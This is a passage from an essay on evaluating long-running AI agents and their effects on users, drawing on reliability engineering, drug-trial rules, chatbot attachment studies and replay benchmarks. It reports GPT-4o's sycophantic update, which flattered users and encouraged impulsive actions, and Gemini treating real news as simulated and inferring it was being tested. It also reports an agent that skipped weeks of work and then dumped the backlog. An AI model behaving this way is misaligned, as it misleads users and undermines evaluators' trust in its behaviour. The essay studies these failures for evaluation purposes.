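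Computing has become much cheaper since then. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers could now simulate very long tests, and that the doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the checks on its results could be trusted. Simulated suppliers raise the same doubt. After four days of fast running, the testers know how the agent copes with its 6,000th message, provided that the messages are realistic, but they still don't know how a real salesperson would treat it after six months.

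### Speeding up the wear

Manufacturers have the same problem with products that should last for years, and accelerated life testing solves part of it. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing machine bearing. Half of these bearings fail within 12 years if the owner washes eight loads a week. If an engineer runs the machine 16 times a day, or 112 loads a week, half fail within about ten months.

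Running loads back to back is a valid way to test a bearing faster if it wears out after a certain number of loads, however closely they follow one another. Engineers have to check that assumption for each product. A toaster needs to cool down between slices, or the heat that builds up will change how long it lasts. Some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Products can also deteriorate while nobody is using them, and extra use doesn't speed that up.

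Instead of raising the rate of use, engineers can raise the temperature, voltage or humidity, and then calculate how long the product would last under normal conditions. The main rule is that the test must produce the same kind of failure as ordinary use. In one test of light-emitting diodes, the harshest combination of heat and current produced a new kind of failure. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use.

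Escobar and Meeker also cite the reliability engineer Evans, who thought it reasonable to speed up a test tenfold but said that much larger factors "tend to be figments of the imagination". A simulation that covers six months in ten hours speeds up the test more than 400 times. That may be fine for failures that depend only on the number of steps, since a language model doesn't need to cool down between messages, but the simulation doesn't speed up failures that depend on the calendar.

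The wholesaler could try to speed up its real suppliers by sending them ten times as many requests for quotes. Some might learn the agent's habits in a tenth of the time. Others would probably stop replying to a customer who asks for 50 quotes and buys once, which is a different failure from the one under test. A supplier that reviews its prices every quarter would not review them any sooner.

There is also no obvious equivalent of turning up the heat. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Testers can make simulated suppliers more dishonest, but they have no formula for predicting failures with ordinary suppliers from failures with very dishonest ones. Manufacturers also use extreme tests to find weak points in a design, rather than to predict how long a product will last.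 They still have to check whether each failure could happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that spent heavily on removing a fault that customers would never have encountered. The tricks that Anthropic's staff played on the office shop were, in effect, a test for weak points.

### Why drug regulators ask for a full year

Drug companies can't speed up how a patient's body responds to a drug, and regulators don't let them make up for missing months with extra patients. The international guideline ICH E1, reproduced in full in the European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Companies are expected to treat about 1,500 people, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for at least a year.

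Most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months, so the large short-term group will reveal the common ones. The six-month group is meant to show whether side effects become more or less frequent over time, and to catch delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. Regulators also worried that a few serious harms might increase with time or appear only after six months, so they want 100 people treated for a year.

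The figure of 100 is partly a matter of judgment. According to the guideline, if none of the 100 patients has a serious side effect, there is reasonable assurance that the rate over a year is no more than 3%. This follows from the rule of three. Regulators don't expect the trials to find harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

Treating 1,200 patients for a month gives a company the same total exposure as treating 100 patients for a year, and it takes 11 months less. But it would not reveal harms that begin in month seven.

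Regulators also want more patients or longer treatment if animal studies or similar drugs suggest late harm, and they may want more data when the drug's benefit is small. Companies can usually apply for approval with six months of data. In the European Union the one-year results could arrive after approval, but regulators in the United States and Japan wanted them before it. The FDA's *Guideline on Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the American edition, was not legally binding.

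A similar plan would suit agents fairly well, with many short deployments, fewer that last six months and a small group that lasts a year. The numbers don't transfer, because regulators based them on what they knew about side effects, and nobody has comparable data on when long-running agents fail. Copies of an agent also share one model, so they vary less than patients do, and the deployments would need to differ in their suppliers, staff and kinds of business.

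### When the model is replaced before the trial ends

Unlike a drug, an AI agent probably won't stay the same during a year-long trial. Anthropic's office shop and the café in Stockholm both changed models within months. If the wholesaler insisted on a year of real running, it would have good evidence about a model it no longer wanted to use, and it might have spent that year with a worse agent. This is a strong objection, and I don't think anyone could run a full-year trial of every new model.

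 The wholesaler can still learn something from an older model's record, and how much depends on what has changed since.

IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict. Small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the old record is still evidence, though it is hard to say how much weaker. But replacing the language model is a bigger change, and the new model may haggle quite differently from the old one.

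Littlewood and Strigini offer a rough way to judge a developer's track record. If *n* products in a row have met a standard, and the tester had no earlier view, the chance that the next one meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five models that met the standard, the sixth has a 6/7 chance of meeting it, or about 86%. They think this is probably optimistic, since it assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

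*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines the old system's record with tests of the new one. Suppose a tester is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the worst average failure rate that fits these beliefs is about 11%, because the remaining doubt leaves room for a new system that fails every time. A few tests without a failure largely rule that out, so the worst case drops to 0.5% after ten such tests and to about 0.1% after 1,000. More tests can't bring it below the 0.1% that the tester claimed for the old system.

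So ten clean tests can achieve a lot when there is also a good record to rely on. But if a failure takes 90 days to develop, each test has to last 90 days. The wholesaler can run all ten at once, but it still has to wait three months for the results. It also needs a reason to be 90% sure that the new model is no worse after 90 days of running, and one-day tests of both models can't provide that.

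Much of what takes a long time to build up lies outside the model, which helps the wholesaler when it changes models. If suppliers usually need about three months to notice a buyer's habits, or staff stop reading orders after about six weeks, those figures are likely to be roughly right for the next model too. The failures that change most from one model to the next, such as losing track of old orders, depend largely on the number of steps, so testers can check them again within days. They can also copy the memory file and open orders from the old deployment and see how the new model handles them. This is useful because the new model will have to work from notes it didn't write and with suppliers who learned to deal with its predecessor.

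Evidence from an old model carries over least well to a new one when a failure develops slowly and also depends on how the particular model behaves, as it would if the new model haggled less predictably. A limited release would let a few deployments run for a long time before the rest depend on the new model. The wholesaler could also keep the old model for important work until the new one has built up a record. Littlewood and Strigini describe something similar in space projects, some of which used relatively old computers partly because certifying new ones took so long.

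## Testing for changes in real users over weeks and months

When the wholesaler replaces its agent's model, its two employees keep the habits they formed with the old one. If they stopped reading the agent's orders in March, a switch to a new model in July probably won't make them start again.

People who use an AI system for months can gradually change in several ways. They may come to trust it to get things right. They may delegate more and let it act without checking each step. They may rely on it for things they used to manage in other ways, and lose skills they no longer practise. Some people also become attached to a system and would be upset to lose it.

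Testers can invent a user who is already in any of these states. For example, they could write 200 evenings of conversation between a chatbot and a lonely man, who then says he has cancelled dinner with his sister to stay in and chat. If the chatbot replies that this sounds like a lovely evening, the developer has found a fault worth fixing. But the test doesn't show how often real users reach that state, or whether 200 evenings with this chatbot would lead anyone to cancel dinner, because the testers made up the conversations and his decision.

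Simulating a year in which a user grows fonder of the chatbot has the same weakness, because a language model determines how the attachment develops.

| What builds up | What an invented history or simulated user can test | What takes real people to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the system admits doubt to a user who believes everything it writes | How quickly users stop doubting it |
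| Delegation | Whether an agent takes bigger risks after 200 instant approvals | Whether reviewers stop reading, and when |
| Reliance | Whether it helps a user learn a task or just does the task again | How many users give up their other ways of doing it |
| Lost skill | Whether it explains its work well enough for a rusty user to check | Whether people do worse without it |
| Attachment | How it replies to a user who dreads losing it | How many users get attached, and how they cope afterwards |

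### Trust and delegation

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with 750 sessions let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to steadily growing trust. That may be right, but the study is observational and other explanations would fit.

Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may only have been getting round to changing a setting they never liked, as Anthropic itself notes. The agent was also improving, so users may have stepped in less often because it failed less often, rather than out of carelessness. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

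The rise could also come from which users stay. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 new users approve everything automatically from the first day, and the other 800 never do. Suppose also that the automatic approvers are keener and so more likely to stay, with 60% of them reaching their 750th session but only 20% of the others. That leaves 120 automatic approvers among 280 experienced users, or 43%, which is more than double the original 20% although nobody changed their habits. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to check how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved at the start.

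The approval rate is also a poor measure of how carefully users review requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they still read some of what the agent sends them.

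Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This decline happened within a single session, so it depends on the number of requests, not on months of elapsed time. Testers can measure it in days if they hire real people. It isn't clear how well the result carries over to ordinary work. The participants had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic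 also published the results to argue for having software check the commands instead.

On 14 August 2026, that software check became the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans. The February figures therefore describe habits people formed under a setting many new users no longer see. Changing one default can make evidence about users out of date, even if the model stays the same.

The wholesaler could use the same method. Once a month, a manager could slip a fake order with an extra zero into each employee's queue, make sure it never reaches a supplier, and note whether the employee catches it. Six months would give only 12 results, which is enough to reveal a sharp drop in attention but not a gradual decline. An employee who catches a fake will know that fakes exist and may read more carefully from then on. That would be good for business, but the wholesaler would no longer know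 how attentive its employees would have been without the fakes.

### Skills that people stop practising

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from studies of doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors who find them more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Some hospitals now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and researchers have studied how well doctors find adenomas when it is off.

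*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

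The study was not randomised. The two periods covered different months, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after the change may have differed from those who had one before. If the centres tended to use the software on patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining patients would drop even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a fall, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

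A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Six of the 13 doctors ended with a lower share than they began with, five with a higher one, and two with about the same.

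These results conflict less with the Polish ones than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so their improvement could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

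Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients during the months when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Lost skill may come back once people have to work without the software. The Polish timing is probably more relevant to someone planning an AI deployment, because an outage would happen while people are using the system regularly.

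A stronger design would give the software to a random half of the doctors and test both halves without it on the same dates, so that seasonal changes and ordinary learning would affect both groups alike. If the wholesaler had 40 buyers, it could do something similar by having all of them negotiate a few orders by hand every month, but with two employees it can only watch for obvious trouble.

### Month-long trials of chatbots

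Researchers have run randomised trials on reliance and attachment. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,539 people in the United States to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

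At the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Because every group had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the holidays and time of year had caused either change. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. They also depended more on the chatbot emotionally, scoring about 0.1 higher on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of extra daily use. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so lonely people may have talked longer, or longer talks may have made people lonely.

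Randomisation lets researchers compare the three kinds of chatbot more confidently, but comparing only users who chatted for the same amount of time weakens that advantage. Fang and colleagues reported that, at equal chatting time, text users became more dependent than voice users. But the type of chatbot affected how long people chatted, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. A text user who chats for six minutes a day is therefore keener than most text users, while an expressive-voice user who does so is about average. Matching by time compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

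A good trial also gives the comparison group another activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. If everyone had chatted, the researchers might have blamed the companion for a habit that almost any pleasant daily activity can create.

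Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth and the length of use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, professed feelings and tried to build a friendship, while the coldest avoided all of this. In one trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

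In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A one-session test would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting advantage almost threefold. Giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to its appeal, so the gap probably narrowed because the people changed, not because of anything the model had stored.

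By contrast, attachment grew. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness increased over the month, faster with warmer versions of the chatbot, while participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. Researchers can write a farewell scene for a simulated user, but that user has no daily access to lose.

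Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also associate with addiction. Four weeks of conversation did not measurably improve participants' mental or social health. The effects were modest, though, and the participants were paid volunteers who had not sought out a companion.

### The GPT-4o update and its retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. By April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and OpenAI had made five major updates to the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the latest update went wrong.

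The update combined several changes that had looked good individually. One added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of skills and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions and usage with those of people on the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease and released the update.

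OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The small user test measured whether people liked replies when they got them, and flattery does well on that measure. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that it does less well after 20 sessions. OpenAI did not measure whether users made worse decisions or whether they still valued the flattery a month later.

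The flattery itself, however, appeared within two days of the update reaching everyone. A staged test could also have found it, for example with an invented conversation in which a furious employee wants to send a resignation letter at midnight. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but hadn't made that research part of its release process. So the missing test was of how the model treats a person in a given state, which testers can write in advance. Nobody knows what months of the flattering version would have done to people, because OpenAI withdrew it within days.

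OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good, and to offer some updates first to people who opt in. These volunteers are likely to be ChatGPT's keenest users, so they may miss problems that would put off or harm other people.

Attachment to GPT-4o became obvious only when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users could have it back. According to OpenAI (2026), some of these users wanted more time to move creative work to a new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

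Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Thousands of messages about the model came in during a live podcast with Altman, who said on the show that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". Some users tried to rebuild the model on their own computers with the help of the version OpenAI still sold to developers.

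It is hard to tell from this how common attachment was. The 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, but only paying users could choose the model, so it understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who had the choice. It also counts people who kept the model for practical reasons. The protesters were the people who cared most. Still, no test before May 2024 could have shown how users would react 15 months later, because nobody had used the model for that long. A developer that wants to know in advance could occasionally ask long-term users how they would feel about losing the system, or take it away from a few consenting users for a week and see what they do.

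### Choosing how to follow users

Depending on the question, a developer who wants to find such changes earlier can run a randomised trial over several weeks, survey a panel of consenting users over a longer period, or track measures in its own data by how long people have used the system.

A trial is the best way to find out whether one version of a system changes people more than another. But Fang and colleagues paid people $100 to talk to a chatbot every day, and most participants had never used a companion chatbot. Their situation was very different from that of someone who turns to a chatbot at three in the morning after a divorce. Researchers also can't ethically assign people to use a chatbot for six hours a day, and much of the concern is about use that heavy.

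Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, Fang and colleagues' 981 participants would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week. Researchers would need more than 14,000 people in each group to expect ten.

Panel surveys can follow real use over a longer time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship at the end. Those who stayed more involved had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of this link.

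The researchers took account of people's well-being at the start, which makes this better evidence than a single survey. But they asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, a year later, alongside current chatbot use, so the study can't show whether isolation or chatbot use came first. Someone whose friends moved away during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result. Isolation and chatbot use can also reinforce each other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, a 2026 study of why people use chatbots, cites earlier research in which lonely people turned to AI companions and continued use then deepened their isolation.

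Trials, panels and products all lose people. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot, and 700 rate it 7 out of 10 while 300 rate it 3, for an average of 5.8. Over six months, nobody changes their rating, but 70 of the satisfied users and 210 of the unhappy ones leave. The average among the 720 who remain is 6.5. Even if each of them had lowered their rating by half a point, the average would still have risen to 6.0. A developer that surveys only current users would conclude that people grow happier with its chatbot over time.

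Dropout can also have the opposite effect. In Zhang and colleagues' panel, the people who came back had started with lower well-being and lighter use than those who didn't. Comparing everyone in the first survey with everyone in the second would have shown well-being falling even if nobody had changed. Almost 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website by then, so many probably dropped out for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The researchers statistically corrected for who returned, but the correction can't fully account for differences they never measured.

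Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues rightly kept them in the analysis with their use set to zero. Researchers should keep surveying people who stop using a product. In a trial, they should also compare everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who gave up. Fang and colleagues instead excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, wrote too little or answered surveys late. Their 981 participants are the 39% who were willing and able to talk to a chatbot every day for a month.

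A developer's own data are the cheapest evidence and cover the most people, but it is hard to separate the effects of length of use from other differences between users. Someone with a year's experience signed up a year before a new user, when different people were joining, and has used several versions of the product. The developer can reduce this problem by following everyone who joined in the same month and counting those who leave.

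The developer also has to decide what to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI didn't match some existing measures, including those based on time spent. An hour a day may be a problem for one person and a normal part of work for another. Tracking only hours may also miss someone who uses a chatbot for five minutes before every decision.

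The most useful compromise is probably to randomise users inside the real product. When a developer releases an update, it can keep a random 1% of users on the old version for several months, with their consent, and survey both groups, including the people who leave. This doesn't delay the release, which matters to a company that made five major updates to one model in a year. Some people would go on using a worse version, and the developer would need to stop early if either version harmed people.

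Even this comparison measures only the difference between two versions. If both make people equally dependent, the two groups will look the same and the developer will see no problem. To measure the effect of having the chatbot at all, the developer would need a group without it, and by 2026 many people in that group would use a competitor's chatbot instead.

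## Testing against outside events and the passing date

Outside events are easier to reproduce in tests than a user's attachment to a chatbot, because testers can replay recorded events to any agent and use a simulated clock to skip the time between them.

### Weeks of recorded news

ReLiveGym, which Jin and colleagues released in October 2026, is an example of this approach. They collected news articles from a public web archive, company filings from the US financial regulator, prices from three exchanges, and posts and comments from ten Reddit forums. They also collected minute-by-minute prices from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as elections.

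Each item in the collection is stamped with the time it became public. When an agent searches for news at noon on 10 April, the software returns only items that were public by then, and a Reddit post shows only the comments it had at noon. The clock advances only when the agent waits, not while the model thinks. If the agent waits six hours, the software skips ahead six hours and makes available the items published in that time.

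The eight tasks run for between two weeks and two months of simulated time.

| Task | Simulated time | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Four weeks, in three different periods | Warn that a Polymarket price will jump, up to 24 hours before it does |
| Forecasting | 31 days | Keep current probabilities for 60 questions |
| Settled questions | 45 days, in three different periods | Judge from news alone when a question's outcome is certain |
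| Popular posts | 30 days | Pick new Reddit posts that will get 50 comments within a day |
| Daily digest | 30 days | Send ten of yesterday's popular posts every day |
| Price check | 14 days | Report three prices every hour |
| Company filings | Two months | Enter the filings of 33 companies in a web form before the market next opens |
| Broker account | 14 days | Place a protective order within two hours of each trade, and answer demands for extra funds within four |

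Jin and colleagues tested eight of the cheaper models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, because stronger models would have used up the fixed budget for each run. They also varied how the agent woke up. It could choose how long to sleep, write a small program that watched for events and woke the model, or follow a regular schedule to which it could add its own appointments.

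OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did best on tasks that needed judgment, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus did best on routine ones. When predicting price jumps, no model averaged more than 17 out of 100 on a score that rewards correct warnings and penalises false alarms.

Results often depended heavily on how the agent was woken. GPT-5.6 Luna entered only 10% of the company filings correctly and on time when it chose its own sleeping times, against 76% when it wrote a watching program. Waking more often did not always help. Agents that forecast on a regular schedule woke most often, and each time they tended to push their probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, which left them confident and wrong.

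In one run of the daily digest, Anthropic's Claude Haiku worked normally for the first week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. A test that ended after a week would have missed this failure. The three weeks of sleep were simulated, so the failure didn't depend on real time passing. Runs with this setup cost $6.39 each on average, so a developer could afford hundreds.

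Repeated runs of the same setup also differed a lot. Jin and colleagues took the five strongest models on each task and divided the variation in scores into shares due to the model, the way of waking, the combination of the two, and differences between repeated runs. Differences between repeated runs made up the largest share on every task. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's hourly price reports averaged 68 out of 100 when it chose its own sleeping times, with a standard deviation of 43, so some runs must have been nearly perfect and others nearly useless. The shares are rough because each setup had only three to six runs.

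Some of this variation comes from luck on single decisions, which evens out over a longer test. The rest comes from habits that an agent keeps for a whole run. In the popular posts task, agents that chose a sleep interval at the start rarely changed it. A Qwen run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. A longer test would not even out these differences, so testers need more runs to see them.

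Jin and colleagues could reduce the problem by starting three copies at once, counting only the picks of whichever had done best so far, and stopping the weaker ones on days 2 and 7. In the popular posts task, this raised the average score in every setup they tried. The wholesaler couldn't do the same with real suppliers, who would notice three buyers from one company negotiating for the same paper cups.

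### Deadlines that pass while the model thinks

Stopping the clock while the model thinks makes sense for an agent that acts a few times a day, but it hides delays that matter when the agent has only minutes. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clock running. Its 1,120 tasks take place on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order the cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

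OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best overall score at 42%, but it completed none of the tasks that tested timing. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, it completed 34% of them. With the same change, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went from 8% to 27%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be quicker, but a test with a stopped clock would not show whether they are.

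*ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind Gaia2, contrasts that software's running clock with the one in Vending-Bench, which moves only when the agent acts. In Vending-Bench, all new sales arrive together each simulated morning, so a model can't miss a customer by being slow. This is harmless for most of the wholesaler's orders, but testers would need the running clock if a supplier offered surplus gloves to whoever replied first.

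Gaia2 uses short tasks with invented events to test whether an agent can keep up with a changing situation. ReLiveGym tests whether an agent is still doing its job after three weeks.

### What a recording leaves out

A recording doesn't show how the world would have reacted to the agent. Jin and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which the agent reports, forecasts or fills in forms. In the broker task, the trades follow a fixed schedule set by someone else. But the problem can return in the popular posts task, where the recording contains the comments people left when no agent had recommended the post. If a large app used the agent's picks, readers would follow its recommendations, and some posts would become popular because the agent had predicted they would.

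A recording also can't extend past the present, and to test a given model it has to begin after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the simulated clock is no use, because the model may already have learned in training what the clock holds back. Jin and colleagues therefore used only data from after 1 March 2026.

A test can replay a month of events in hours by skipping the clock forward, but only after those events have happened. Suppose a developer trains a model on data up to January 2026 and wants to release it in June. The developer has at most five months of events that the model hasn't seen. To replay a full year of them, it would have to wait until January 2027, when it would probably have a newer model.

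Older models allow longer tests. Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* gives January 2025 as the end of Gemini 3 Flash's training data, so by December 2026 testers had almost two years of unseen events to replay to it. Such tests could help researchers study how agents in general cope with long runs, but they are weaker evidence about the model a company is about to release.

Testers also have to know when a model's training data ends, and the model itself is a poor source for that date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates it by asking about events from successive periods and finding where the answers get worse. For xAI's Grok 4, that point was in late 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked directly. A tester who relied on that answer might have replayed news from the spring of 2024 as if it were new to the model, and would have overestimated its forecasting ability because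 its training data already covered that period.

For the same reason, every recording becomes a weaker test over time. Once developers train later models on text from the spring of 2026, the current version of ReLiveGym will partly test what those models remember. Jin and colleagues published their data collection software so that others can build newer versions. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays 90 days of news day by day and asks agents to revise their forecasts, also lets testers update its data. Replay tests therefore need regular updates, and scores from different years won't be directly comparable because the events will differ.

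Running more agents through the same recording adds no new events. If there was no port strike in April 2026, even a thousand runs through that month won't show how the agent handles one. Using several periods helps. Jin and colleagues ran the breaking news task over three separate months, which gave them 88 price jumps to predict.

Rare events are still likely to be missing from the records. A kind of event that happens on average once a century has about an 18% chance of appearing in 20 years of records, and about a 0.3% chance in four months. An event that has never happened won't be there. Testers can shuffle old tariffs, raise them or combine them with old strikes, but only in ways they can imagine. They can also invent an unprecedented event, but the test wouldn't show how often to expect it.

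### The cost of inventing the future

The wholesaler's testers could set the clock to next June and make up the news instead of replaying the past. This takes little work if the agent reads only what they give it, but a great deal if the agent can use the open internet, as a purchasing agent normally would.

In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vojta gives the example of faking the current date. A tester could filter all the agent's web traffic to replace today's date with a false one, but the agent would still come across online shops selling Christmas goods in what is supposed to be summer. A second AI could rewrite those pages too, but it would then have to keep thousands of websites consistent with one another.

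The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of sources. Ten sources make 45 pairs that might disagree, and 100 sources make 4,950. An invented tariff on paper cups, for example, would have to appear on the customs website, in suppliers' quotes, in trade news and probably in the share prices of paper companies.

Some sources also carry dates that testers can't rewrite. Vojta mentions blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and certificate transparency logs, which are public records of websites' security certificates. Cryptography makes it essentially impossible to create a convincing false entry in either.

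The main advantage of replaying real events over inventing them is that the details already agree. In a recording of last April, for example, the weather, prices, news and shop displays all came from the same month. Testers only have to keep the agent off the live internet, which is why agents in ReLiveGym search a stored collection of articles.

### Models that doubt the present

Even a perfectly consistent future might not be convincing, because some models have doubted real events that happened after their training.

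Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Its replies rejected the real date and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

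Search did not always resolve a model's doubts about the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, collects examples from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before its answers. When the model looked up who led the US Department of War, it answered correctly, but its reasoning treated the 2026 news reports as satire or an alternate reality. For another question about recent US politics, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that it was probably in a test. It took the correct date in its instructions as further evidence of a test. Its answers were nearly always reasonable, and the main problem was the extra time and text that its doubts added.

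Google knew about the problem, and its guide tells developers to add the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year" to Gemini 3 Flash's instructions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, measured "date confusion" by asking Gemini to summarise 800 documents dated 2026, and tried to find its cause.

The team took an early version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been trained as an assistant and gave it that training with 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, another developer's model. Date confusion appeared when the example answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the Olmo training data. Removing the examples that mentioned dates made almost no difference, but replacing Gemini's answers in those examples with Olmo's got rid of the confusion. The confusion therefore seems to come mostly from the example answers a developer uses, and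 old training data alone doesn't explain it. Other models may have much less of it, so testers should check each model separately.

Some failures that look like disbelief have a simpler cause. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

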